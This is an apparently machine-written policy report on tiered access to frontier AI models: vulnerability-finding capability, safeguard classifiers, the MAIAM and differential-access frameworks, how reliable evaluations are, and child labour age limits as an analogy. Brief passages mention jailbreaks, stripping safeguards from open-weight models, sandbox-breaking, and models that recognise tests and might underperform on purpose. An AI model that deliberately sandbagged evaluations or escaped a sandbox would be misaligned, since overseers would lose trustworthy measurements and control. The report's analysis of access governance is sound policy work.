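# Graded permission to use AI systems: tiers, grounds for access and who sets them

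## What it means to grade access to an AI system

Graded access to an AI system means that different users have different levels of permission to use it. Each level, or access tier, has its own entry conditions and limits on use. Anyone with an account can use the lowest tier, while a higher one may admit only organisations that have applied and passed a check. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now grade access to their strongest models because of what those models can do in computer security and, in Anthropic's case, biology.

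In November 2026, for example, Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes. Anyone may use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards that stop it from giving certain kinds of help. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing security work or biomedical research must apply to use it. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in a test built from 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because Fable is the same model, the figure also describes its capability, in the sense of what a model can do without restrictions, but Fable's users are allowed to use much less of that capability.

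Finding flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the safeguards when it first released such a pair, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Someone repairing a hospital's network needs to know where it is weak, and so does someone trying to extort money from the hospital. A developer that answers everyone helps the extortionist, but blocking the question fails the person making repairs. Developers who grade access try to avoid both problems by finding out something about the person asking.

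### Holding a model back

Training stores what a model learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers. When a developer hosts a model, it keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests through a website or an API (a channel for requests from other programs). Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the host can then monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, cut a user off, or withdraw the model.

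Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Toh and Jain oppose releasing the most capable models this way, but they grant that open weights let people run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, reproduce one another's research and audit the model independently. However, the developer loses all of the host's powers over each downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hosting is therefore nearly a requirement for graded access.

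Developers of hosted models train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and can block an exchange regardless of what the main model would have done. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company tunes its classifiers for cybersecurity. The classifiers allow clearly benign requests and block plainly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). Fable's classifiers also block ambiguous requests, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which a defender and an attacker might word identically, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless.

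Graded access is useful for ambiguous requests. A classifier often cannot determine how to classify such a request from its wording alone, but information about the sender sometimes resolves the ambiguity.

How much legitimate work a filter blocks depends on how wide the blocked field is and how cautiously the developer sets the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers aimed at chemical weapons on 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude and found that they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Fable 5's classifiers, which covered most of biology and chemistry as well as offensive security, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic conceded that they were stricter than ideal. The two figures measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Blocked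 users still get an answer from a weaker Claude model.

Newer designs also try to use less compute. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe, a statistical test on the model's internal activity that takes little compute. A second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier of the whole exchange. Of the four systems the researchers compared, this one was the hardest to break and used the least compute, and they considered its refusal rate acceptable.

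None of these controls is fully secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that jailbreaks, attempts to get a model past its safeguards, succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate. Developers respond by combining several imperfect defences.

To learn what needs safeguarding, developers test a model for dangerous capabilities by giving it tasks from a hazardous field. According to the same report, company safety frameworks commonly call for developers to evaluate the model before adding any safeguards and to analyse the remaining risk afterwards. A result above a set threshold triggers stricter treatment. OpenAI's scale has a "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical" and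 released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Because the rating applies to the model, a further rule is needed to determine who may use it.

### From staged release to tiers of users

The early debate was about when to release models. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months, until everyone had access to the same models. It used the time to study possible harms with outside partners.

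Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers keep hold of their systems and offer people "controlled, arm's length interactions" with them. The aim was to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while keeping the safe ones available. Under this proposal, the developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. Today's tiers for hosted models depend on the developer doing both.

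A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but gives its developer less control over the risks, while more closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies. A system can also become more open before its developer intends. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

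Solaiman treated gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. She thought it was unreliable for downloads because researchers share files with each other, but still useful as a barrier. She also pointed out that gating gives power to whoever does it.

Toh and Jain complain that this whole literature is about what a developer releases and through which interface, and that it doesn't settle who downstream may have a given capability. This is a little unfair to Solaiman, who recognised the question but did not work out which groups should get access or what they should have to show to get it. Toh and Jain begin to answer it by proposing three tiers. The tier for learning allows anonymous use, and open weights are appropriate there. The tier for research and development requires registration and identity checks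 that tighten as capability rises. The frontier tier is limited to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public download.

### Four decisions

Arguments about releasing AI models tend to treat four decisions as one: how capable a system may be, who may use it, for which uses, and who decides. Toh and Jain separate the first two, and the other two are just as clearly distinct in actual products.

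Developers largely determine a model's capabilities during training. While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic limited their gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, so they are roughly level with the company's Opus 5.5 in those areas. Vetting users cannot add skills that training left out, so this limit applies to Mythos users as well as everyone else.

In OpenAI's programme for security workers, by contrast, permission varies while capability stays nearly fixed. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for jobs such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, allows authorised penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's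 consent. It comes with stronger verification and account controls. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

A developer can also set limits on users and uses separately. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones, so their approval would not extend to security work. Since November, business customers who have never joined Anthropic's verification programme for security work can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Because the product narrows what customers can do with the model, Anthropic can be less strict about who they are.

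Deciding who gets access involves two roles. A designating body decides where tiers begin or which uses count as hazardous, and a gatekeeper applies the rule to a particular applicant. With driving, a legislature sets the minimum age and an examiner fails an applicant who runs a red light. In the company programmes of 2026, the developer largely fills both roles and also sells the product.

Keeping the four separate clarifies what an argument proves. Evidence that a model is too dangerous to release usually shows only that releasing it to everyone for every purpose is too dangerous.

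### Permission and its alternatives

In this report, a permission involves checking a particular applicant before they use the system. Several other kinds of rule address the same harms in other ways.

A ban closes off a use to everyone, or to everyone in some class, and no one can gain access by showing evidence of good character. Most permission schemes include bans. For example, OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems, even for verified defenders.

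Liability, by contrast, lets anyone go ahead and makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. This spares the harmless majority the trouble of applying, which is a large advantage. It works badly when the victim cannot find the culprit or the culprit could never pay for the damage, and either could happen with a cyberattack. With AI, it is also unclear whom to hold responsible. Solaiman cites research in which only about half of the specialists in language technology thought that professionals should be held responsible for the misuse of a system they had made public.

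Other rules place duties on the developer, whoever its users are. The EU's AI Act imposes transparency and safety requirements on makers of general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither kind of duty by itself determines who may use a system, but a duty can lead to a rule about access. Under its safety framework, Naver, a South Korean internet company, either releases a system with an identified risk to authorised users only or withholds it until the company has added further safety measures.

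### Four applicants

It helps to have some definite people in mind. Suppose a software maker has announced a flaw in one of its products, and four applicants each ask an AI model for help in confirming that the flaw affects a particular system:

- a 15-year-old who is learning about computer security;
- a skilled independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them;
- the security team of a hospital, which has little skill and a great need;
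- an expert with a clean record and bad intentions.

The request is ordinary in security work, and it falls in the ambiguous band. Its mildest form is a check of version numbers. A stronger form is a working demonstration that the flaw can do damage, which is better evidence but also more useful to an attacker. In OpenAI's published examples, each step requires a higher access tier. Default GPT-5.5 declined to write the demonstration and offered a version scanner instead. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would run it against a live target.

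If all four applicants type the same sentence, no one can tell them apart by what they wrote. Access has to depend on some fact about the user, called a ground of permission. The candidates are age, competence and vetting (a check on who people are, whom they work for and whether they can be trusted). An age limit excludes the student but admits the malicious expert. The hospital may well fail a test of skill. Vetting by employer excludes the independent researcher, and a search of the malicious expert's record finds nothing.

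Which of these people should get the help, and what should they have to show first? Who should draw up the tiers and the lists of hazardous uses, and can anyone enforce such rules against people determined to evade them? Lawmakers and regulators have faced versions of these questions before, with child workers, drivers, crane operators and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

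## What an access tier measures

Before a developer can decide which of the four applicants to admit, it has to decide what the tier contains. A tier can grade at least six different things about an AI product:

- training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into making the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations);
- tested capability, meaning how well the model does on tasks from a given field;
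- autonomy, or how much the model does before a person checks its work;
- domain of use, such as tutoring or running a power grid;
- strength of safeguards;
- form of output, which may be open conversation, working code, or only a finished article such as a patch that repairs a flaw.

A model's general ability and its dangerous capabilities can differ widely, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5 as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks. But the AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that it was weaker at attacking computer systems and at dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. The two models would share a tier if tiers were based on general ability, but might not if they were based on hacking ability.

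A model's purpose is also an unreliable guide to what it can do. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, Anthropic said this skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, with no training aimed at security.

Even the restrictions on a product don't track its capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, in the company's test on public vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Yet anyone could use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

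Training compute is the crudest of the six measures, but a developer can measure it before the model exists. Toh and Jain would use it to set a minimum tier for models trained with more than a certain amount. A model trained with less isn't necessarily safe, because developers keep learning to get more capability out of each operation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed duties for large developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the figure that EU law also uses. It added that dangerous models may come to need less, in which case a threshold based on capability might make sense. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards or output, so it can't distinguish Fable 5.2 from Mythos 5.2, which are the same model.

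### Grading the system

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) combines several of these measures. They propose that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to do harm, and should depend on evidence that the system is safe.

The three tiers are named after purposes. AI for Learning serves students, teachers and the curious public, who can learn most of what they need from a small model. AI for Exploration serves researchers, developers and businesses, and its lower end may include open downloads. Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable systems, for work in fields such as defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure.

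An assessor places a system in a tier by scoring it from 1 to 3 on each of four axes. The capability score, T_C, is based on compute, benchmark results and tests for dangerous capabilities. The dangerous-capability tests should count most at the boundary between tiers 2 and 3.

The autonomy score, T_A, comes from a five-level scale. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans and stops at checkpoints for human approval. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards tier 3.

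The domain score, T_D, is higher in fields where the worst outcome is worse, such as biological design or the control of infrastructure. The usage and safety score, T_S, combines the purpose for which the developer offers the system with the evidence that the system is safe. The tier is the highest of the four scores:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A firm might use a model of middling ability to run its purchasing. Tests put the model below the frontier, so T_C = 2. It places orders for days at a time without human input, which is autonomy level 3, so T_A = 3. Office purchasing is not a high-consequence domain, so T_D = 1, and the developer offers the model as a general base for business software, so T_S = 2. The highest of these scores is 3, so the model belongs in the frontier tier, which is open only to vetted organisations, even though it contains no dangerous knowledge. If the firm required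 a manager's approval before each order, the model's autonomy would fall to level 2. Assuming level 2 earns a score of 2, the model would drop to tier 2.

In this example, the tier depends on the firm's rule about approvals, not on how the developer trained the model. That makes sense in terms of risk, but it is awkward for whoever assigns tiers, because any competent programmer can wrap a tier 2 model in software that lets it run unattended.

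Taking the maximum is cautious because a good score on one axis can't offset a bad one, so a developer can't get a hacking model into tier 1 by calling it educational. However, the rule doesn't account for how risks combine. Toh and Jain write that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse, but under this rule a system that scores 2 on every axis stays in tier 2, while a weak assistant can be placed in a higher tier just because it runs for a long time.

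A separate formula limits how widely a developer may offer the system. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). Then

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where B is a ceiling that depends on capability C, autonomy A, domain consequence D and the usage and safety indicator S. Toh and Jain require that B never rise as C, A or D rises, and never fall as S rises:

∂B/∂C ≤ 0, ∂B/∂A ≤ 0, ∂B/∂D ≤ 0, ∂B/∂S ≥ 0

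There is also a limit on capability itself, C_max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. B reaches 0 there.

The ceiling, B, depends on the expected risk R and a tolerance R_max that a regulating body would choose. B is the largest X for which R stays within R_max. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tolerance is 10 units of expected harm, and that a model would cause 50 units if anyone could download it, 12 if it were hosted with identity checks, and 4 if only vetted organisations had access. Only vetted access is within the tolerance. If better safeguards cut the figure for hosted access to 8, the ceiling would rise to include everyone willing to show identification.

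Nobody has the real values, and Toh and Jain label their curves as illustrative. The conditions on B exclude very little by themselves. A ceiling of 0 for every system satisfies them, and so does a ceiling of 1 for every system short of C_max, which is the unrestricted release that Toh and Jain oppose. In practice, the ceilings depend on the risk estimates and the tolerance, which someone still has to supply.

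The fourth axis, S, has a different fault, which is that it combines two things. In the formula for the ceiling, a higher S means stronger evidence of safety and permits wider access. In the formula for the tier, S also includes the declared purpose, and a more serious purpose raises the tier. Software that controls a power grid might have both an excellent safety record and a high-stakes purpose, and a single value of S cannot express both. Splitting S would fix this. Declared purpose would help set the tier, and demonstrated safety would widen or narrow access within it. Toh and Jain describe something close to this in words, except that they would also provisionally move a system up a tier if its developer has not yet shown that it is safe.

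### Matching systems to users

Under MAIAM, an assessor grades the system, and the conditions for users follow from the grade. Differential access, a cybersecurity strategy that a group of researchers set out in 2025, starts instead from the aim of giving people who protect computer systems an advantage over people who attack them. Its proponents think developers focus too much on what an attacker could do with a capability and too little on whether defenders could safely use it. Attackers can steal a model or build their own, which leaves defenders without access worse off than before.

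The strategy has three approaches, which shade into one another:

- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer might publish the model, or offer early access and subsidies to defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.
- Manage access, for medium risks. The developer checks users and gives some of them more than others.
- Deny by default, for the highest risks, such as a system that would give poorly equipped criminals the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get in.

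A developer chooses among these in six steps. It assesses the model's capabilities, sets a goal, assesses and selects defenders, settles on an approach, works out the strategic arrangements, and then works out the technical ones. The proponents suggest rating capabilities from 0 to 6, on a scale that follows one by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Level 2 is the skill of an apprentice, level 4 that of an expert, and level 6 that of a well-resourced state. If a model scores 2 in one area of security and 5 in another, the developer uses the 5, taking the maximum as MAIAM does.

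A more specific goal leaves fewer candidates for access. The goal of "fewer flaws in open-source software" still allows many candidates. The obvious ones are the projects' own developers if the aim is to catch flaws while people are still writing the code, and security researchers if it is to clean up code already in use.

Two qualities then decide a defender's priority. Maturity is how secure and well run an organisation already is, and whether it has the staff to use AI. Criticality is how much other people depend on it. The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. The hospital among the four applicants is critical but immature, and the independent researcher is roughly the reverse. Few people depend on the researcher directly, but a flaw the researcher reports may be in software that millions use.

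The strategy's proponents want advanced capabilities to go only to organisations that meet a baseline of security, yet their first priorities include critical organisations with weak security, such as the hospital. They get round this conflict partly by giving the model to security companies, which then supply their products to the hospital.

The proponents sketch four schemes to show how the pieces fit together:

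| Sample scheme | Who gets access | What they get | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established suppliers, for example in energy | Early or expanded use of models, with government help in testing and selling products | Promote access |
| Authorisation for security researchers | Many independent researchers and academics | Dual-use help that a filter withholds from other users, in return for closer logging | Manage access |
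| Rapid response force | A smaller group of major software and security companies | Models for finding flaws before release and patching them faster | Manage access |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Very few people directly; other defenders get the results | Simulated attacks of the kind a state could mount | Deny by default |

MAIAM gives each system one grade, while differential access gives an answer for each pairing of system and user, so the hospital and the researcher can get different answers. This requires a lot of judgement about users, and proponents of differential access concede that developers still need principled guidelines for telling one class of user from another. The strategy also covers only cybersecurity.

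### Three awkward products

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same capability, so MAIAM should put both in the frontier tier. Toh and Jain let good safeguards widen access only within a tier, so Fable could not be offered to the public. If the "system" being tested were instead the model together with its classifiers, Fable would score lower on security tasks and might drop a tier, but only for as long as the classifiers work. Outside security tasks, the two products barely differ. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

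Differential access closely resembles Anthropic's programme for security workers. That programme has had three tiers since October 2026, and all three include the company's most capable models, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers therefore differ in their safeguards rather than in the models they offer.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder for both frameworks to classify. OpenAI mainly changed how readily the model helps, so a test of ability would hardly distinguish it from GPT-5.5. MAIAM can separate them through S, since weaker safeguards mean narrower access, or by counting infrastructure security as a high-consequence domain, though the second distinction depends on the product's description. Proponents of differential access allow safeguards to lower a model's capability level, so a developer could separate the two by testing each version as users receive it.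 Under either framework, the tests have to cover what a product will do for its users as well as what it is capable of.

Users of the third product cannot talk to the model at all. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code scanner, and announced plans to put it into other companies' security tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Someone who can only receive a list of patches cannot prompt the model for an exploit. MAIAM has no axis for this, because X measures how broad the access is, not what people can make the model do once they have it. Differential access does cover it, through testing as a service and a more general proposal that developers provide narrow tools instead of a general model.

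A finished patch can still help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was and they can use that knowledge against anyone who hasn't installed it. In May 2026, when Claude Security ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, its reports also included steps to reproduce each flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Security enters public beta with Opus 4.7 vulnerability scanning and patching* (2026). Defenders can use those steps to check that a repair works, but attackers can use them too. The narrow output stops the user from directing the model, which helps considerably, but it still reveals some dangerous information. Anthropic says the scanner is for code that the customer owns. That condition is important because anyone can copy the code of an open-source project.

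These cases suggest grading a whole configuration, meaning a model with its safeguards, tools and interface. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed something similar before any of these products existed. Its matrix combines four ways of using a model (chat, an ordinary API, an API for retraining, and a download of the weights) with four groups of users (governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public). A developer would test what the model can do in each mode of use, estimate each group's skill and resources, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. This is a lot of work, because the matrix has sixteen cells for every model, and a new tool or a better retraining method could change the answer in any of them.

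### How steady the test scores are

All of these schemes need tests that can tell a tier 2 system from a tier 3 one, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 raises doubts about whether current tests can. One problem is that a score depends heavily on what the testers give the model to work with. Language models had scored 72% or less on a set of hacking puzzles called InterCode-CTF until researchers reached 95% by improving the prompting and supplying ordinary Linux tools and Python packages. If a tier boundary were set at 80% on these puzzles, a model's tier could depend on who ran the test. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic likewise built supporting software that let models complete complex attack sequences they had previously failed.

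Simulations can also overstate what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. ITPro's *Anthropic targets vulnerability detection gains with Claude Security public beta* reports that the institute concluded the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network. The institute could not confirm that the model would get through good defences, partly because no one was actively defending the simulated network.

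Scores from different companies may not be comparable. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two companies used different tasks. A common cut-off of 70% would therefore not hold both models to the same standard.

Tests can also stop registering gains in capability, as Anthropic's clearest evaluations had by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then the company had rewritten two of its thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give people trying to make such weapons significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk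 Report*, objected that the new wording covers only one route to such weapons. Models that arguably met the old threshold now fall short without any change in what they can do, though the new wording may well be more precise.

Even detailed results can leave the decision to judgement. Anthropic assessed the biological risk from Mythos 5.2 by giving teams 16 hours for research tasks on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees that the model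 fell short of the next biology threshold but complains that nobody could tell what number would have reached it.

There is no agreement on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of about 1.9 times and potentially up to 3. Any boundary near 2 would fall inside that range. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

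Models can also recognise tests, which makes their scores harder to trust even if they don't cheat. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The problem is most obvious in tests of conduct, such as whether a model breaks rules when it thinks no one is watching. It could also affect tests of ability, if a model did badly on purpose and was placed in a less restricted tier as a result.

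Still, tests can detect big jumps. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in developing exploits by itself on tasks where Mythos Preview did so consistently, and the choice of tools or wording could hardly explain a gap that large. Tests are much worse at placing a boundary within a series of modest gains, such as those in several of the 2026 releases.

### Dangerous compared with what

Even with better tests, a boundary could be absolute, fixed at some level of danger, or relative to what people can already get without permission. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons are absolute in form, but it sometimes also compares its own models. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Proponents of differential access compare hosted models with open-weight ones, and they see a case for promoting access to a hosted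 model once open-weight models match it.

The main argument for a relative boundary is that a restriction does good only if it keeps someone from getting something they couldn't get elsewhere. If the malicious expert can download an equally good model, turning away the hospital deprives it of a tool without hindering the expert. On this view, tiers are temporary. Anthropic described its early restricted release of Mythos this way, as a chance for defenders to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

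But a boundary set relative to existing open models can loosen over time. If one developer publishes weights slightly more dangerous than the last, its rivals can cite them to relax their own rules, and many small steps can add up to a large one. It is also difficult to compare a hosted model fairly with an open one. Testers would have to give the open model equally good tools and remove its safeguards, as a determined user would. Even if the two models proved equally capable, the hosted one could still put harmful help within reach of more people, because running a large open model takes hardware and skill.

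Whether a relative boundary is enough or an absolute limit is also needed depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company that hosts a model can compare it with open alternatives every few months and adjust its tiers, so a relative boundary suits it reasonably well. A company that publishes weights also needs an absolute limit, because it cannot take them back and other developers will measure their next models against what it has made freely available.

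## Age limits in labour law and in rules for chatbots

Once a developer knows what a tier contains, it needs a rule for who may use it. Age is the simplest ground for access. Governments have used it for more than a century to keep young people out of dangerous work, and some now use it to limit what chatbots may do with children.

### How labour law grades work by age

The main treaty is the *Minimum Age Convention* (1973), or Convention 138, of the International Labour Organisation, a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers agree on labour standards. The organisation wrote it to replace a series of treaties, dating back to 1919, that each covered particular industries. A country that ratifies the convention must set a general minimum age for work of at least 15, and no lower than the age at which compulsory schooling ends. Countries whose economies and schools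 are not developed enough may initially set the minimum at 14.

Light work can begin at 13, or at 12 in countries that start with the lower general minimum. It must be unlikely to harm the child's health or development and must not interfere with school. The minimum age is 18 for work likely to endanger a young person's health, safety or morals. A country may lower this to 16 if it first consults employers' and workers' organisations, fully protects the young people involved, and ensures they have had adequate instruction or training in the relevant branch of work.

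Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, work outside farming falls into three age bands, with details in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Child Labor Regulations, Orders and Statements of Interpretation*. Children of 14 and 15 may do only the jobs on a list, which includes office work, running a till, tutoring and computer programming. They may work at most three hours on a school day and 18 hours in a school week.

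The rule reverses at 16, when young people may do any job not barred by a hazardous occupations order, a US Department of Labor rule that keeps under-18s out of a particular kind of dangerous work. The department's *Child Labor* lists 17 such orders outside farming, on subjects such as explosives, roofing and power saws. Federal law does not limit the hours of 16- and 17-year-olds, as the Federal Register's *Child Labor Regulations, Orders and Statements of Interpretation* (2010) explains. The child labour rules stop applying at 18.

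When a new kind of job appears, 15-year-olds can't do it until an official adds it to their list of permitted jobs, even if it is harmless, while 17-year-olds can do it until an official adds it to their list of forbidden jobs, even if it is dangerous. The more cautious method makes sense for the younger group. AI products differ in a similar way. A code scanner that can only find and repair flaws works like a list of permitted jobs, while a general chatbot with classifiers is open to every request that its developer hasn't thought to block.

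The European Union's *Council Directive 94/33/EC on the protection of young people at work* (1994) has bands much like those of Convention 138:

| | Convention 138 | US federal law, outside farming | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or listed work | From 13, or 12 in some countries | From 14, in permitted jobs only | From 14, or 13 for a few hours a week in some kinds of work |
| Work in general | From 15 or the end of compulsory schooling, whichever is later | From 16 | From 15 or the end of compulsory schooling, whichever is later |
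| Hazardous work | From 18, or 16 with training and full protection | From 18, with exceptions for trainees in some trades | From 18, with exceptions for training that requires it |

The directive differs from US law in how it treats older teenagers. EU countries must generally limit 16- and 17-year-olds to eight hours a day and 40 hours a week and keep them off night shifts. The directive also defines hazardous work mainly by why it is dangerous. For example, countries must forbid work with a risk of accidents that young people can't be expected to recognise or avoid because they lack experience or training or pay too little attention to safety. An annex gives examples but is not exhaustive, and employers must assess the hazards before a young person starts. It is easier for a US employer to look up a machine by name, but the US rules may not cover a new machine, which a European employer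 would still have to assess.

### A 16-year-old and a meat slicer

Federal law lets a 16-year-old work in a delicatessen, even until midnight on a school night, although state law may be stricter. But Hazardous Occupations Order 10 bars the teenager from using a power-driven meat slicer, even for cheese or bread, and from cleaning its parts. The ban applies no matter how careful the manager thinks the teenager is.

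The age limit would still apply if the teenager's mother owned the shop. Parents may employ their own children below the usual minimum ages, but not in manufacturing, in mining or in any occupation with a minimum age of 18.

Order 10, however, is one of seven non-farm orders with exemptions for apprentices and student-learners. A student-learner must be taking a vocational course and have a written agreement signed by the employer and the school. The school gives safety instruction, and the employer follows a schedule of progressively harder tasks. Any slicing must be incidental to the training, intermittent, brief, and closely supervised by someone qualified and experienced. A student-learner who completes the training and graduates from high school may then do the job before turning 18. Under the child labour rules, an 18-year-old may use the slicer without any training.

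Some exceptions depend on the machine instead of the worker. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds may use a pizza-dough roller if it has enclosed gears, guards that keep fingers out of the rollers and switches that stop it when someone removes the back or sides. All these safeguards must be working and must not have been overridden. The case for offering Fable 5.2 to the public also depends on working safeguards.

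Farms have separate, much looser rules. The minimum age for hazardous farm work is 16, so a 16-year-old may drive a forklift on a farm but not in a warehouse. Children employed by their parents on a farm the parents own or operate may do hazardous work at any age. Other children can generally start farm work outside school hours at 14, or at 12 with a parent's written consent. A 14-year-old employee can qualify to drive a larger tractor by taking a safety course and passing a written and a practical test. The danger of the machine can't explain why the rules differ, because a forklift is no safer on a farm than in a warehouse.

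### The argument for using age

The case for age limits rests on three premises:

1. Below a certain age, people tend to judge a risk less well or to suffer more from it.
2. Checking someone's age is cheaper than checking their judgement.
3. An age limit treats everyone alike.

If all three are true, it seems reasonable for a law to go by age without examining each person.

The premise about judgement and vulnerability combines several claims. The EU directive says young workers need protection because they lack experience, may be unaware of risks and have not fully matured. Training can address inexperience and ignorance, which helps to explain why all three bodies of law make exceptions for trainees, but it can do little about immaturity. Nor can it reduce physical vulnerability, such as a growing body's sensitivity to radiation, and the US order on radioactive substances sensibly has no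 exemption for student-learners.

Injury statistics support this premise only in part. Young workers generally have more non-fatal injuries than older workers but fewer fatal ones. They do a lot of physical work and are more likely to be new to a job, and newcomers of every age get hurt more often, especially in their first month. Some of the apparent effect of age therefore comes from inexperience or from the job itself. But a low injury count among 16-year-olds wouldn't prove that slicers are safe for them, because the law keeps most 16-year-olds away from slicers.

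Any improvement in judgement with age is gradual. A limit of 18 excludes some careful 17-year-olds and admits some reckless 19-year-olds, and moving the limit changes the size of each group but eliminates neither. The limits differ across the three bodies of law, and between US farms and warehouses, which suggests that lawmakers set them as compromises rather than by finding the age at which people become safe.

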